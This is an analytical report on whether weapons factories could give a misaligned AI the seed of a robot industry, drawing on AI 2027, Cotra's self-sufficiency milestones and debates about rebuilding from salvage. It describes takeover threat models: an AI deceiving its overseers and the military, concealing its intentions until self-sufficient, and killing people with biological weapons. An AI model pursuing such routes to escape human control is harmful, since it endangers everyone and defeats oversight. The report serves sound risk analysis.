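# Could Weapons Factories Give a Misaligned AI the Start of a Robot Industry?

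## What is being asked, and why factories matter to an AI takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who worry about such systems use "takeover" to mean that one or more AIs gain lasting power that people cannot reverse. Much of the discussion is about software, but AI runs on chips in data centres, and people build the data centres, mine the metals, operate the power stations and repair what breaks. An AI that turned against those people would still need other people or machines to do their work.

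The arms industry is one possible source of machines for that work. An arms plant here means a factory that makes drones, missiles, shells or explosives, or assembles them from bought parts. If a misaligned AI controlled such a plant, could it be converted to make the robots, tools and parts of a wider industry, or is it too specialised and too dependent on its suppliers? How an AI might come to control a plant is a separate subject.

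### Why an AI would need a replacement for human work

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even if AIs outnumbered people, people could still attack or shut down the sites housing most of the servers. AIs trying to defeat humanity would therefore need their own property, where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots and military equipment.

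Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made the idea more precise in January 2026. Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the chips, power supply, industry and robots they depend on, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

Just to keep running, the AIs would have to direct robots to repair power equipment and buildings. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips, but those gains run out. After that, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips using lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and build new buildings and power sources. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for exhausted materials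 and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition covers which machines are in place as well as what AI can do. An AI clever enough to run every step would still not meet it if people did the hands-on work at power plants and there were too few robots to replace them, though Cotra allows that the AI might find a creative way around the shortage. Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that once AIs could learn physical skills quickly, the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and joints that let a machine move things. Factories would have to make those actuators. In Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to making robots, much as civilian factories switched to military goods in wartime, whereas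 this report asks about starting with arms plants.

Under Cotra's definition, AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also cause their own collapse. A takeover could still come before self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

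For that reason she also proposes weaker milestones, and she discusses several of them with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee expects full self-sufficiency decades later than she does, if it comes at all. One milestone concerns how many people must keep working to sustain a given population of AIs, and another concerns how skilled those people must be. The AIs might need experienced chip-plant engineers, or they might manage with untrained people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed instructions. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could start to matter a lot.

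*Planned Obsolescence* offers another scale, based on how much output a sector would lose if its people vanished. A sector reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when that loss first drops below 100%, meaning it would still produce something, however poorly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. Today, every major sector would lose all its output. In Cotra's example of farming, tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would sit idle without farmers. Factories that advertise a small workforce may depend on people in the same way. One that has cut nine in ten of its workers may still make nothing without the rest.

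### Inside a drone plant and a shell plant

Small attack drones called FPVs (first-person view) dominate drone production in Ukraine. The pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera. Militarnyi's *First Fully Ukrainian FPV Drone Assembled in Ukraine* lists the parts: a frame, motors, propellers, a camera, a signal transmitter and receiver, a flight controller (the small computer that keeps the drone steady) and a speed controller for the motors. Ukrainian producers used to buy almost all of these from Chinese firms, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'*, and some now come from Ukrainian factories. In either case, most drone plants start with parts made by others.

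The work on site is largely fitting, wiring and checking. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes the process at Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer. One worker used to assemble four to six drones a day. The company then split the job among nine workers in a line. One puts the frame together, the next adds the motors, another does the wiring, and the rest do the later steps. An inspector at the end returns any faulty drone to the assembler. A drone now comes off the line every three minutes, which would be 160 over an eight-hour shift, or about 18 per worker on the line. The company at least tripled each worker's output by reorganising human labour.

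A drone may need more work after it leaves the factory. *Every drone has its own personality* (ArmyInform, 2026) describes a workshop where soldiers receive most of their drones fully assembled but still modify nearly every one to suit the mission. On the supply side, the Snake Island Institute, which studies Ukraine's defence industry, found that much of the country's local production is assembling large units from imported components and raw materials.

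Making a 155 mm artillery shell from bar steel takes far heavier equipment. *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* (Hurd, 2023) describes how the United States does it. Two plants in Pennsylvania, at Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, turn steel from Ohio into hollow shell bodies. A plant in Iowa fills the bodies with explosive and seals them. Plants in Virginia and Tennessee make most of the propellant and charges. The head of the Scranton plant says in AFP's *In Scranton, aging US factory makes shells for Ukraine* (2024) that soldiers fit the fuse in the field for security reasons.

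*Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts* (Hansen, 2020) describes the steps at Scranton. Presses forge hot steel billets into tubes, and inspectors check the dimensions while the metal is hot and again after it cools. Machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes and mills, that shape metal and can make parts for other machines) then cut the tubes. A press forms the nose, a furnace hardens the steel, and a final round of machining brings the body to its exact size before painting and shipping. The filling plants put in the explosive, add other components and box the result, which the industry calls load, assemble and pack (Shephard Media, *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*).

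None of these sites makes a complete shell on its own. An AI that held Scranton would have presses, furnaces and machine tools, but no steelworks or explosives. If it held the Iowa plant instead, it would have equipment for handling explosives but probably much less for shaping metal. Both are arms plants, but an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

The plants also differ in how many people they need. BAE Systems, a British arms company, has just opened a filling plant at Glascoed in Wales. *BAE opens Britain's first fully automated shell factory* (Allison, 2026) reports that robots and driverless vehicles will run it with limited staff, although production at scale must wait for live trials. ProPublica found that an American attempt to automate the metalworking stage, at a General Dynamics factory in Mesquite, Texas, never produced a usable shell. Robot arms caught fire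 and smashed into other equipment, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (Army Times, 2026) reports that the contractor was trying to adapt lines built for an older type of 155 mm shell to a newer one. Switching between shell types is a much smaller change than switching from shells to robots. But the Army had rushed the contract and bought unproven machinery, so Mesquite is better evidence about that project than about automated factories in general.

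### Seed, bootstrapping, closure and doubling time

The vocabulary for growing an industry from a few machines comes mostly from space engineering. Launching a whole factory to the Moon would cost far too much, so engineers asked how little they could send if the factory built the rest of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) sketched one such design, and *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed a lighter one.

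The *seed* is the stock of machines, materials and skills from which growth starts. In Freitas and Zachary's design, it is a 100-ton package of mining robots, chemical plant, workshops and computers.

*Bootstrapping* means using a small set of machines to make more and different machines until a full industry exists. Metzger and colleagues propose that the first robots on the Moon build crude equipment, at roughly a 1700s standard, and improve it over several generations until the industry can make its own computer chips. The initial set of machines, called the seed, cannot copy itself, and the second generation is more primitive than the first. An arms plant that could not build another arms plant might therefore still serve as a seed. In the lunar plan, however, people on Earth willingly send up electronics in the early stages.

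*Closure* is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a productive system can make for itself. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives the example of 80% closure, where 20% of the mass of each new factory has to come from elsewhere. Outside parts are the items a system must get from elsewhere, such as chips or precision gears. They are nicknamed "vitamin parts" (Freitas and Zachary) because the system needs only small quantities of them but fails without them.

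Closure compares a factory's output with the factory itself, so a factory that makes complete drones has a closure near zero if it cannot make its own benches, tools and test equipment. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that for full closure, a factory must make every component of itself and every tool that makes those components. Freitas and Zachary show that this list of parts is finite if each part in the system adds, on average, less than one new kind of part through the machines that make it. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever. At an average of one half, 100 parts require 50 more, then 25, and so on, and the total approaches 200.

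*Doubling time* is how long a productive system takes to build another system of its own size. Freitas and Zachary's 100-ton seed makes 100 tons of its own components a year, so its doubling time is one year. They allow another year for setup, so growing to N times the original seed takes T = 1 + log₂N years. A thousandfold expansion takes about eleven years.

Unless an industry reaches full closure, its supply of outside parts has to grow as fast as the industry itself. If the seed has mass M and closure c, the nth doubling adds M × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of new equipment, and a fraction 1 − c of that must come from outside. A 100-ton seed at 80% closure needs 20 tons of outside parts for its first doubling, 40 for its second and more than 10,000 for its tenth. Metzger and colleagues insist that closure must eventually be full because the cost of launching even tiny computer chips would become prohibitive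 within a few decades. An AI in conflict with its suppliers would face the supply problem much sooner.

### Three questions and three answers

People who argue about captured factories often run three questions together.

*Can the plant make robots?* If motors, joints and chips arrive from elsewhere, the plant only has to assemble them, and workers on a drone line already mount motors on frames and connect the wiring. A plant that managed this would give an AI more machines to direct for as long as the parts kept arriving.

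*Can it make the machines that make robots?* The test here is closure, meaning that the plant, or the industry that grows from it, would have to produce machine tools, presses, furnaces and eventually chipmaking equipment. A drone factory might be able to assemble robots from kits but not to replace a worn-out lathe, while a shell-body works might shape heavy steel for machine frames but have no way to make a circuit board.

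A wider question is whether holding the plant brings a takeover closer by any route, since a takeover does not have to wait for self-sufficiency. Even if the plant never made a robot, its weapons might give an AI power over the people who run everything else. A plant that could make both robots and machine tools would not necessarily bring a takeover closer if it grew too slowly, if an air strike destroyed it, or if an ordinary civilian factory would have served better.

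There are three main answers. The first is that an arms plant could start a robot industry, because it brings together machines, materials and production skills that an AI could redirect to making robots and then more machines. The second is that it could not, because its equipment is too specialised and it cannot run for long without parts and materials from a much larger economy. The third is that the weapons matter more than the factory, because an AI that could defend itself or coerce people could use the industry that already exists.

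## The first view: an arms plant could be the seed of a robot industry

Nobody seems to have argued in print that an arms plant in particular could start a robot industry. People who write about AI takeover usually have car factories or entirely new ones in mind, and people who write about arms production are mostly concerned with wars between countries. The case can still be made by combining arguments about other things. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a scenario in which an arms race between the United States and China gives a misaligned AI the chance to build a robot economy.

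This view combines four claims. Drones are robots, so drone makers already do much of the work of making robots. Other arms plants have machines that can make parts for many products, including more machines. While its industry was still small, an AI could buy or scavenge whatever the plant lacked. An arms race would bring money, land, permission and secrecy that a civilian factory would struggle to get.

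### A drone maker already builds robots

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* counts drones as robots. Manufacturers make about 16 million drones a year, and the war in Ukraine has caused a surge in military drones. In Epoch AI's naive extrapolation of current trends, the world has about 312 million drones in 2031, compared with 75 million humanoid robots.

A cart that carries parts around a factory and an arm that picks them up both need versions of most of the components in an attack drone. Drone workers would be doing familiar work if they switched to building these robots. Small, separate jobs like those on Vyrii's line would also suit an AI that had to direct inexperienced people or clumsy machines.

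Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about cars in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a robot probably needs similar types of components and materials to a car. A drone plant may be an even better match for a robot's electronics and control systems, though a car plant has much more heavy equipment and makes far bigger products.

Epoch AI's robot categories also include machines that can do little of the work people do. The group counts about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them robot vacuums. To replace human work, an AI would need machines that can grip, lift, cut and carry. A drone's motor spins a light propeller very fast, but a robot's elbow has to move slowly and push hard. So a drone plant would provide useful electronics and experience, but probably not the joints.

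Switching from drones to robots might not free a plant from foreign suppliers either, since it might only change which parts the plant imports. The *Robotics Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warns that the United States could come to depend on China for robot hardware and components, as it already does for commercial drones.

### Machines that can make other machines

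Heavier arms plants have some of the equipment that a drone plant lacks. For example, the machine tools at the Scranton shell works could make parts for more machine tools. Some plants also have 3D printers and test equipment that can be used for more than one product.

These matter because humanoid robots would be only a small part of the industry that Kokotajlo describes to 80,000 Hours. He expects an AI to want factory robots, mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles, machine tools and equipment for processing ore. An AI with a shell factory could already shape steel for some of these. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, guesses in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that superintelligent AIs (ones far more capable than any person) would start with technologies that speed up later automation, such as humanoid workers and 3D printers.

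Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. SCSP wants to build in that flexibility from the start. It proposes a network of factories that would serve industries such as car making in peacetime and provide extra capacity in a war, with an office in the Department of Defense to keep track of them. Such a factory would fit the first view much better than Scranton does, because it would be designed to change products.

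Both examples go from civilian goods to weapons, though, and an AI would need to go the other way. Alexander's main example, the Willow Run bomber plant, was a new factory, not a converted one. Ford built it at the government's request, and three years later the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford could already build and staff factories, and it had almost unlimited money and government support. Willow Run is good evidence of how fast a capable company can build under those conditions, but we can learn little from it about what an old plant can be converted to make.

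The claims about drones and machine tools also describe different factories, so an AI that captured only one would have about half of the capabilities the argument relies on. If a government had put AI in charge of much of its arms industry, the AI might have both kinds of plant, and the first view would look considerably stronger. But the seed would then be a network of plants and the transport between them, rather than a single plant.

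### Buying what the seed lacks

The gaps would matter less if the AI could fill them by trade. An arms plant could get electronics by truck, while a lunar industry would have to wait for rockets to bring its early supply.

The seed could need fairly small quantities of outside parts at first. For a seed of mass M and closure c, the outside parts needed over the first n doublings add up to M × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1). A 100-ton seed with 80% closure would grow to 3,200 tons after five doublings and need 620 tons of outside parts. That is about 31 truckloads of 20 tons each, which a medium-sized company could order without anyone thinking it odd. But after ten doublings the total passes 20,000 tons, and tonnage is a poor guide to how hard it would be to get vitamin parts such as chips.

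Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the same pattern in a footnote. They expect trade to help the robot economy most when it is young, because it then depends on shipments from the human economy, which has plenty to "cannibalize". Later the robots can make more for themselves, and they need more than people could supply. For the early phase, Kokotajlo pictures people taking apart their cars and transporting the materials to a smelter. In the scenario's 2029, most human work has become pointless, but a few people still make money by finding unused equipment and selling it for scrap.

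But trade requires willing sellers, which the AI in the scenario finds easily because almost everyone trusts it and it is making them rich. An AI that had openly seized a factory would probably lose its suppliers within days and have to scavenge, and people disagree sharply about how far scavenging could take it. The claim that a seed can be incomplete is therefore most convincing for an AI that nobody is fighting yet.

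### How an arms race could pay for the factories

*AI 2027* is mainly useful for the claim about money and permission. In the version where the race continues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has built a superintelligent AI, Agent-5, by mid-2028. It is misaligned, but its overseers do not know this and nearly always accept its advice. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using its own AI to develop drones, robots and hypersonic missiles, and promises that within a few months it can provide weapons to resist them. Military leaders set aside their discomfort about taking people out of decisions and speed up Agent-5's deployment across the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

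Both governments then create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI acts as the central planner and the authorities waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Very high pay draws large numbers of people who have lost their jobs to AI, and Agent-5 guides them through every detail of construction over smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month. They guess that an isolated zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the human economy shortens that time. In 2029, the two countries agree to end the arms race, under a deal that their AIs designed to benefit themselves. The zones remain, and governments around the world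 create more. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

So the arms race helps the AI a great deal, and the industry keeps growing after the race is over. But governments give Agent-5 new factories, built to its own designs, which are generations ahead of existing ones, and it does not seize any arms plants. Its deployment in the arms industry would presumably have put many existing plants within its reach, but the scenario does not use them as the seed.

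Existing factories do help start a robot industry in the scenario's other ending, where OpenBrain slows down and develops an aligned AI, but they are car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of the car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Robots from the converted plants then help build better factories, which make better robots. AI 2027 acknowledges that this is faster than any past conversion and explains the speed by the superintelligent AIs that supervise individual workers and track every supplier.

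A supporter of the first view could reply that OpenBrain can choose its factories because, in the story, it is worth $10 trillion and has government support. An AI with less money and support might have to take whatever factory it could get. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the arms plant a fallback for an AI in a weak position, and such an AI would also have the most trouble buying parts.

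Outside fiction, there is already political pressure to expand arms production, without a scheming AI to encourage it. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that the United States and Europe should have made an urgent effort to build a Western drone industry tied closely to AI and to combat units. It describes American airbases and carrier groups that could deploy tens of thousands of drones, backed by their own data centres, research and surge production. Alexander expects the pressure to become much stronger once superintelligence is close. In Astral Codex Ten, he compares a country whose economy grows 25% a year with a rival growing at 50%, and calls a delay of more than a year or so "slow-motion national suicide".

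Wartime demand can expand an arms industry very quickly, as it has in Ukraine. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the country makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred at the start of the war. He uses the example to show how fast motivated people can scale up production, but he does not suggest using the drone plants to start a robot industry.

The idea that an arms race would provide secrecy has less support. A weapons plant can turn visitors away and easily explain unusual equipment, but the zones in *AI 2027* are public projects with private investors and huge workforces, and the rest of the world watches the build-up in horror. The funding advantage is also less clear than it first appears. Kokotajlo thinks investors would rush to fund robots even without a race against China, because they would expect to profit. If he is right, civilian factories would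 have plenty of money too.

### What the authors have said since

Eli Lifland, another co-author, described the same sequence in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The AI first directs people to build things. The robots they make then build factories that produce more robots, and the cycle repeats many times. He still attributes the special zones to the race between the two countries, and also to the AI effectively being in charge by then.

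He thinks the AI's patience matters more than any particular factory. The AI in the story waits more than two years after reaching superintelligence because it loses very little by waiting and wants to be extremely sure that its industry can run without people. Lifland says the authors do not feel strongly about the exact length of the delay.

Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside the company that made it than to escape, because the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, and an escaped AI that spread widely might be noticed and unite people against it. If it stayed, it could come to direct the company and then the government. Similar reasoning counts against seizing an arms plant, because the AI would gain one factory and reveal its intentions, when it might have been given hundreds of factories if it had waited.

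Lifland does allow for an AI with less time. If an AI could not make the next generation share its goals, its makers would soon replace it with one that might oppose it, and it might try to escape because it expected to lose either way. Such an AI is probably the most likely to want an arms plant, but it would have the least time to turn the plant into an industry.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts the three-year American shift to war production as a reasonable comparison, but is sceptical of the scenario's claim that superintelligent AIs could do something similar in one year. Kokotajlo defends the figure by arguing that if the best industrialists build about twice as fast as other very good ones, human managers are not close to any natural limit, and a superintelligent AI could be at least twice as fast again. That makes a speed-up of about five times plausible, though still a guess.

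Kokotajlo and Lifland have also changed their dates, though not their view of where the factories would come from. Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work, had moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's own was about 2035. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research.

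*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. A footnote mentions that governments have negotiated "severe limits on AI progress and robot production." These limits would presumably have to cover converted arms plants as well as car factories, or the arms plants would become an obvious loophole.

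### How small could the seed be?

A captured plant would be a much smaller start than the enormous zones in *AI 2027*. In an online discussion of whether an AI could outlive the people who maintain its equipment, one participant guessed that it would need at least something like a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with roughly human abilities. The participant thought these would be fairly easy to assemble once AI was more integrated into the economy, but hard at the time because robots were not good enough. Someone else thought the minimum was far lower, just one solar-powered chip and a single remote-controlled robot that could scavenge parts and build more robots. Neither estimate comes from a detailed calculation, but the longer list is useful for checking what an arms plant would contribute.

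An arms plant would not normally include a data centre capable of running advanced AI. That could change if armed forces adopted proposals like the one in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* to put computing and drone production at the same bases. Drone and shell factories are also not built to generate electricity. Some may have backup generators, but an AI that had captured a plant would have to find fuel for them.

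A drone plant comes closest to supplying the robot factory. It has assembly lines, test equipment and people who understand motors and control electronics, though it would need new designs and stronger joints to build robots with useful hands. Arms plants mostly lack the few dozen capable robots. BAE's new filling plant in Wales will use robots and driverless vehicles to handle shells, but such machines can probably do only a narrow set of jobs.

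An arms plant therefore supplies perhaps half of one item out of four. But the list includes only a small number of robots, which helps the first view. The AI could have them built slowly, by hand, from parts bought before anyone became suspicious, without converting the whole plant. If those robots could really do human work, the AI could move them to a better factory, so the arms plant would not need to become an industry itself.

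## The second view: an arms plant is a dead end

The case against arms plants also draws on two arguments from other subjects. Economists who studied military spending argue that nobody can produce anything with a weapon, so an arms industry takes steel and machines from the rest of the economy and gives nothing back. The other argument comes from a debate over how long an AI's machines would keep working if a takeover stopped the trade that supports them.

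### Weapons produce nothing

The economist Piero Sraffa separated basic from non-basic goods in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). *Basic and Non-Basic Products* (Roncaglia 2009) defines basic goods as those that enter, directly or indirectly, into every process of production. Electricity is an example, because even a potter who fires a kiln with wood needs an axe, and the steelworks that made the steel for the axe runs on electricity. A good is non-basic if an economy can make at least some other things without it. The extreme case is a good that no industry uses, which Sraffa called a "luxury".

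Sraffa gave no examples, but Kidron, in *Western Capitalism Since the War*, argued that arms fit the description better than anything else, since they "cannot under any circumstances enter the production of other commodities". Kidron was a Marxist trying to explain why the rich countries had boomed since 1945 instead of falling back into a slump. He thought military budgets took money that companies would otherwise have invested, which made growth slower but steadier. According to a United Nations study he cited, world military spending in 1962 was about half as large as total world investment. Diverting investment in this way would only hurt an AI trying to build an industry quickly.

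A hypothetical economy with three industries shows why. In this economy, steel and machine tools last only a year in use. Each column shows what it takes to make one unit of a product.

| | One ton of steel | One machine tool | One shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel used up (tons) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Machine tools used up | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Shells used up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economy starts the year with 100 tons of steel and 10 machine tools. If it makes no shells, it can put 40 tons and 6 tools into steelmaking, and 60 tons and 4 tools into toolmaking. It ends the year with 200 tons of steel and 20 tools. If it gives a fifth of everything to a shell works, it gets 400 shells, but the remaining 80 tons and 8 tools become only 160 tons and 16 tools, so the economy grows by 60% instead of 100%.

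Closing the shell works therefore lets the other two industries grow faster. If the toolmakers closed instead, the steelworks could use the last 10 tools to make about 333 tons of steel, but the tools would wear out by the end of the year, and nobody could make any more steel or shells after that.

For any table like this, the fastest the economy can grow with all its industries growing at the same rate is g = 1/λ − 1. Here λ, the table's largest eigenvalue, is the fraction of each year's output that the economy must use up to make that output when it produces goods in the best proportions for growth. In the example λ is one half, so g is 100% a year. The bottom row is all zeros because no industry uses shells, so nothing in the shell column can change λ. Halving the steel and tools that go into a shell would make shells cheaper but leave g at 100%. Halving the steel and tools that go into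 a machine tool would raise g to about 172%.

Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, connects Sraffa's theory of prices and profits to growth. In an economy that pays no wages, which Vienneau compares to a future where robots make robots, the highest possible rate of profit is also the highest possible rate of growth. Bracci (2022), in *Essays on the Prelude to the Critique of Economic Theory*, explains that this rate depends only on basic goods, and that an economy has room for non-basic goods only once it produces more than it uses up. A newly captured plant would have little or no such surplus, so it could spare hardly anything to keep making shells, which are non-basic goods.

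### The product and the plant

Kidron's "under any circumstances" is too strong. Mines and quarries use explosives, though mostly cheaper kinds than shells contain, and a drone without a warhead can inspect a power line. An explosives or drone plant might therefore make something a growing industry needs, though it is harder to think of a use for shell bodies.

Protection is another possible exception. Sraffa admitted that his equations could leave out food and other things workers need to live, even though he called them "essentially basic" in a passage Bracci quotes. Weapons might be similar for an industry under attack, since a steelworks may not last long without them even if they aren't used to make steel. But this would be a reason to keep an arms plant making arms, and it doesn't support the claim that the plant could start a robot industry.

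Levy (2009), in *Parasitism*, objects that many of the 20th century's technological breakthroughs came out of military spending, and that a strict division into basic and non-basic goods hides this. Kidron lists several himself, including computers, diesel locomotives that grew out of submarine engines, and solar cells, which became cheap enough for a mass market through long military production runs. The objection is strong against the idea that military spending never helps civilian industry, but it gives much less reason to think a shell plant would help an AI, because these benefits came from large research programmes and big orders over many years.

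Other Marxists have attacked Kidron for relying on Sraffa. Choonara accepts part of their criticism in *The monetary and the military*, agreeing that equations like Sraffa's tend to assume an economy in equilibrium, though real economies are not in equilibrium. Marxists also dispute whether arms workers count as "productive" when their employer profits from them, and Choonara quotes Marx's view that a tobacco producer is productive even though smoking is not. Neither dispute changes the fact that no industry uses shells as an input. But the criticism about equilibrium also applies to the growth formula, which describes an economy that has already settled into the right proportions, and a single captured plant would be far from them.

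The best reply to Kidron is that although a shell is non-basic, the presses that forge it and the lathes that cut it are basic. In the three-industry example, the shell works uses up 20 tons of steel and 2 machine tools a year. An AI that moved that steel and those tools into steelmaking and toolmaking would raise growth from 60% back to 100%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives this reply some support. It uses records of what 398 American industries buy from one another, and how much equipment they need, to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if machines did all the work. That mix has much more machinery, metal production and other heavy industry than the United States has today, and fewer services and consumer goods. The Scranton shell works has presses, furnaces and machine tools, so it already looks like a small piece of that mix, unlike an office block or a restaurant.

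But the example makes the switch look too easy, because it treats all machine tools as interchangeable. Kidron says much of the equipment for making arms has no alternative use, which is why governments normally pay for it as part of the contract. He also quotes an American official who told Congress in 1963 that setting up a new source of Polaris missiles could take three years and over $100 million in facilities and special tooling. Polaris was one of the most advanced weapons of its time, and the lathes in a shell plant are probably less specialised. Sales of machines from closed plants are better evidence than Kidron's general remark about whether such equipment has other uses.

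### What a plant takes from everyone else

Even a plant full of versatile lathes depends on other industries for its steel. In Sraffa's terms, a shell is not used to make other goods, but making it requires every basic good, directly or indirectly. Vienneau identified more than forty industries that were basic in the United States in 2001, including coal, chemicals, electricity, construction, air transport and insurance. Defence is also on the list, but the data combine it with public administration, education and health, so we can infer little about weapons from its inclusion. A robot industry could presumably manage without some of the others, such as dairy products and clothing, but it would need most of the mining, metals and power.

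Someone would also have to do the work in all those industries. In an older online discussion, a sceptic argued that robots would have to build more and better robots, not just survive for a short time without people, and that this takes nearly every job in manufacturing. Robots would have to do plumbing and electrical work, smelt metal, operate cranes and build cooling systems for the factories. They would also have to drive goods between plants, refuel the trucks and repair the pipelines that supplied the fuel.

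The sceptic called the task roughly "human-body complete", adapting a term from computer science, where solving a "complete" problem would give you a way to solve a whole class of others. On this view, robots that could keep industry going could do almost anything a human body can. The sceptic thought such robots were very far away, and that any company that built them within a year would alarm everyone who worried about AI. AI has become far more capable since then, but the list of jobs is no shorter, and it leaves out the skills that experienced workers have never written down. A shell works like Scranton covers very little of the list, and each of its suppliers relies on others.

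### Could an AI rebuild from salvage?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could start again with far less than a working economy. He argued this in a long online exchange with a critic. The critic believes many people who fear an AI takeover assume, without noticing, that a superintelligent AI would find logistics easy. If logistics stayed hard, the AI would have to spend time acquiring chips and robots, and people would have a better chance of controlling it or making a deal with it.

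Byrnes offered a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and operates two robots remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, they can run another copy of the AI, and they build more robots from salvaged parts.

Byrnes expects the supplies to last. Solar cells can work for 30 years and graphics chips reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. The robots could find decent chips in houses on any street, and he thinks there are hundreds of millions more in big data centres. If one robot broke, another could repair it. The robots would not need to be very good. He notes that students have built remotely operated robots for $20,000 that have no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

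Making new chips would take much longer, but Byrnes thinks the AI could use a far simpler supply chain than people do. Chipmakers print their most advanced circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are much easier to build and can make finer patterns, but they are so slow that an AI might need millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometres. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time might build them anyway, though no company would pay for that.

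The critic thought the machines would fail much sooner and the rebuilding would take much longer. Without modern industry, chips, panels and robots would stop working within weeks or months. The electricity grid would collapse within days, so the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. The critic guessed that if AIs took over before they had automated the economy, it would be at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Resources would be harder to reach, and the surviving AIs would have very little computing power.

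Much of this disagreement was about the grid. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need the grid. He admitted that home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wires. The critic had missed the assumption about solar panels, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

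Byrnes and the critic disagree because they make different assumptions about how much computing, and therefore how much electricity, a capable AI needs. Byrnes expects one chip or less to be enough for an AI as able as a person. The critic expects the first AIs that could transform the world to need much more.

Figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow a rough check. It uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, which implies that a modern server with eight chips could do the work of about 30 brains. The server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 400 watts per brain. A rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a day and night, so each AI would need about six panels and some batteries, which is close to what Byrnes has in mind. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. An AI that needed a hundred times as much computing would use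 40 kilowatts and need nearly 600 panels, which two clumsy robots would take a long time to collect and wire.

Even with enough electricity, the robots might not multiply. In a related discussion, another participant suspected that a robot made from old car parts would be less reliable and less precise than the robot that built it, and that the original would meanwhile be wearing out. Growth depends on how many working successors each robot builds before it breaks. Suppose the first robot builds three, but each generation manages 30% fewer per robot than the one before. Successive generations would have about 3, 6, 9 and 10 robots, then 7, and would keep shrinking. The lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues could survive a similar dip in quality because it would receive electronics from Earth.

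An arms plant could help with this problem, because a lathe with power, steel and sharp cutting tools can cut a shaft as accurately for the tenth generation of robots as for the first. The plant would be most useful to an AI that had power and robots but could not make accurate parts. In other cases it would matter less than the first view implies. An AI that could not keep a few robots running could not run a forge either, and one that could rebuild from household scrap would not need a weapons factory, because every town has cars, chips and solar panels.

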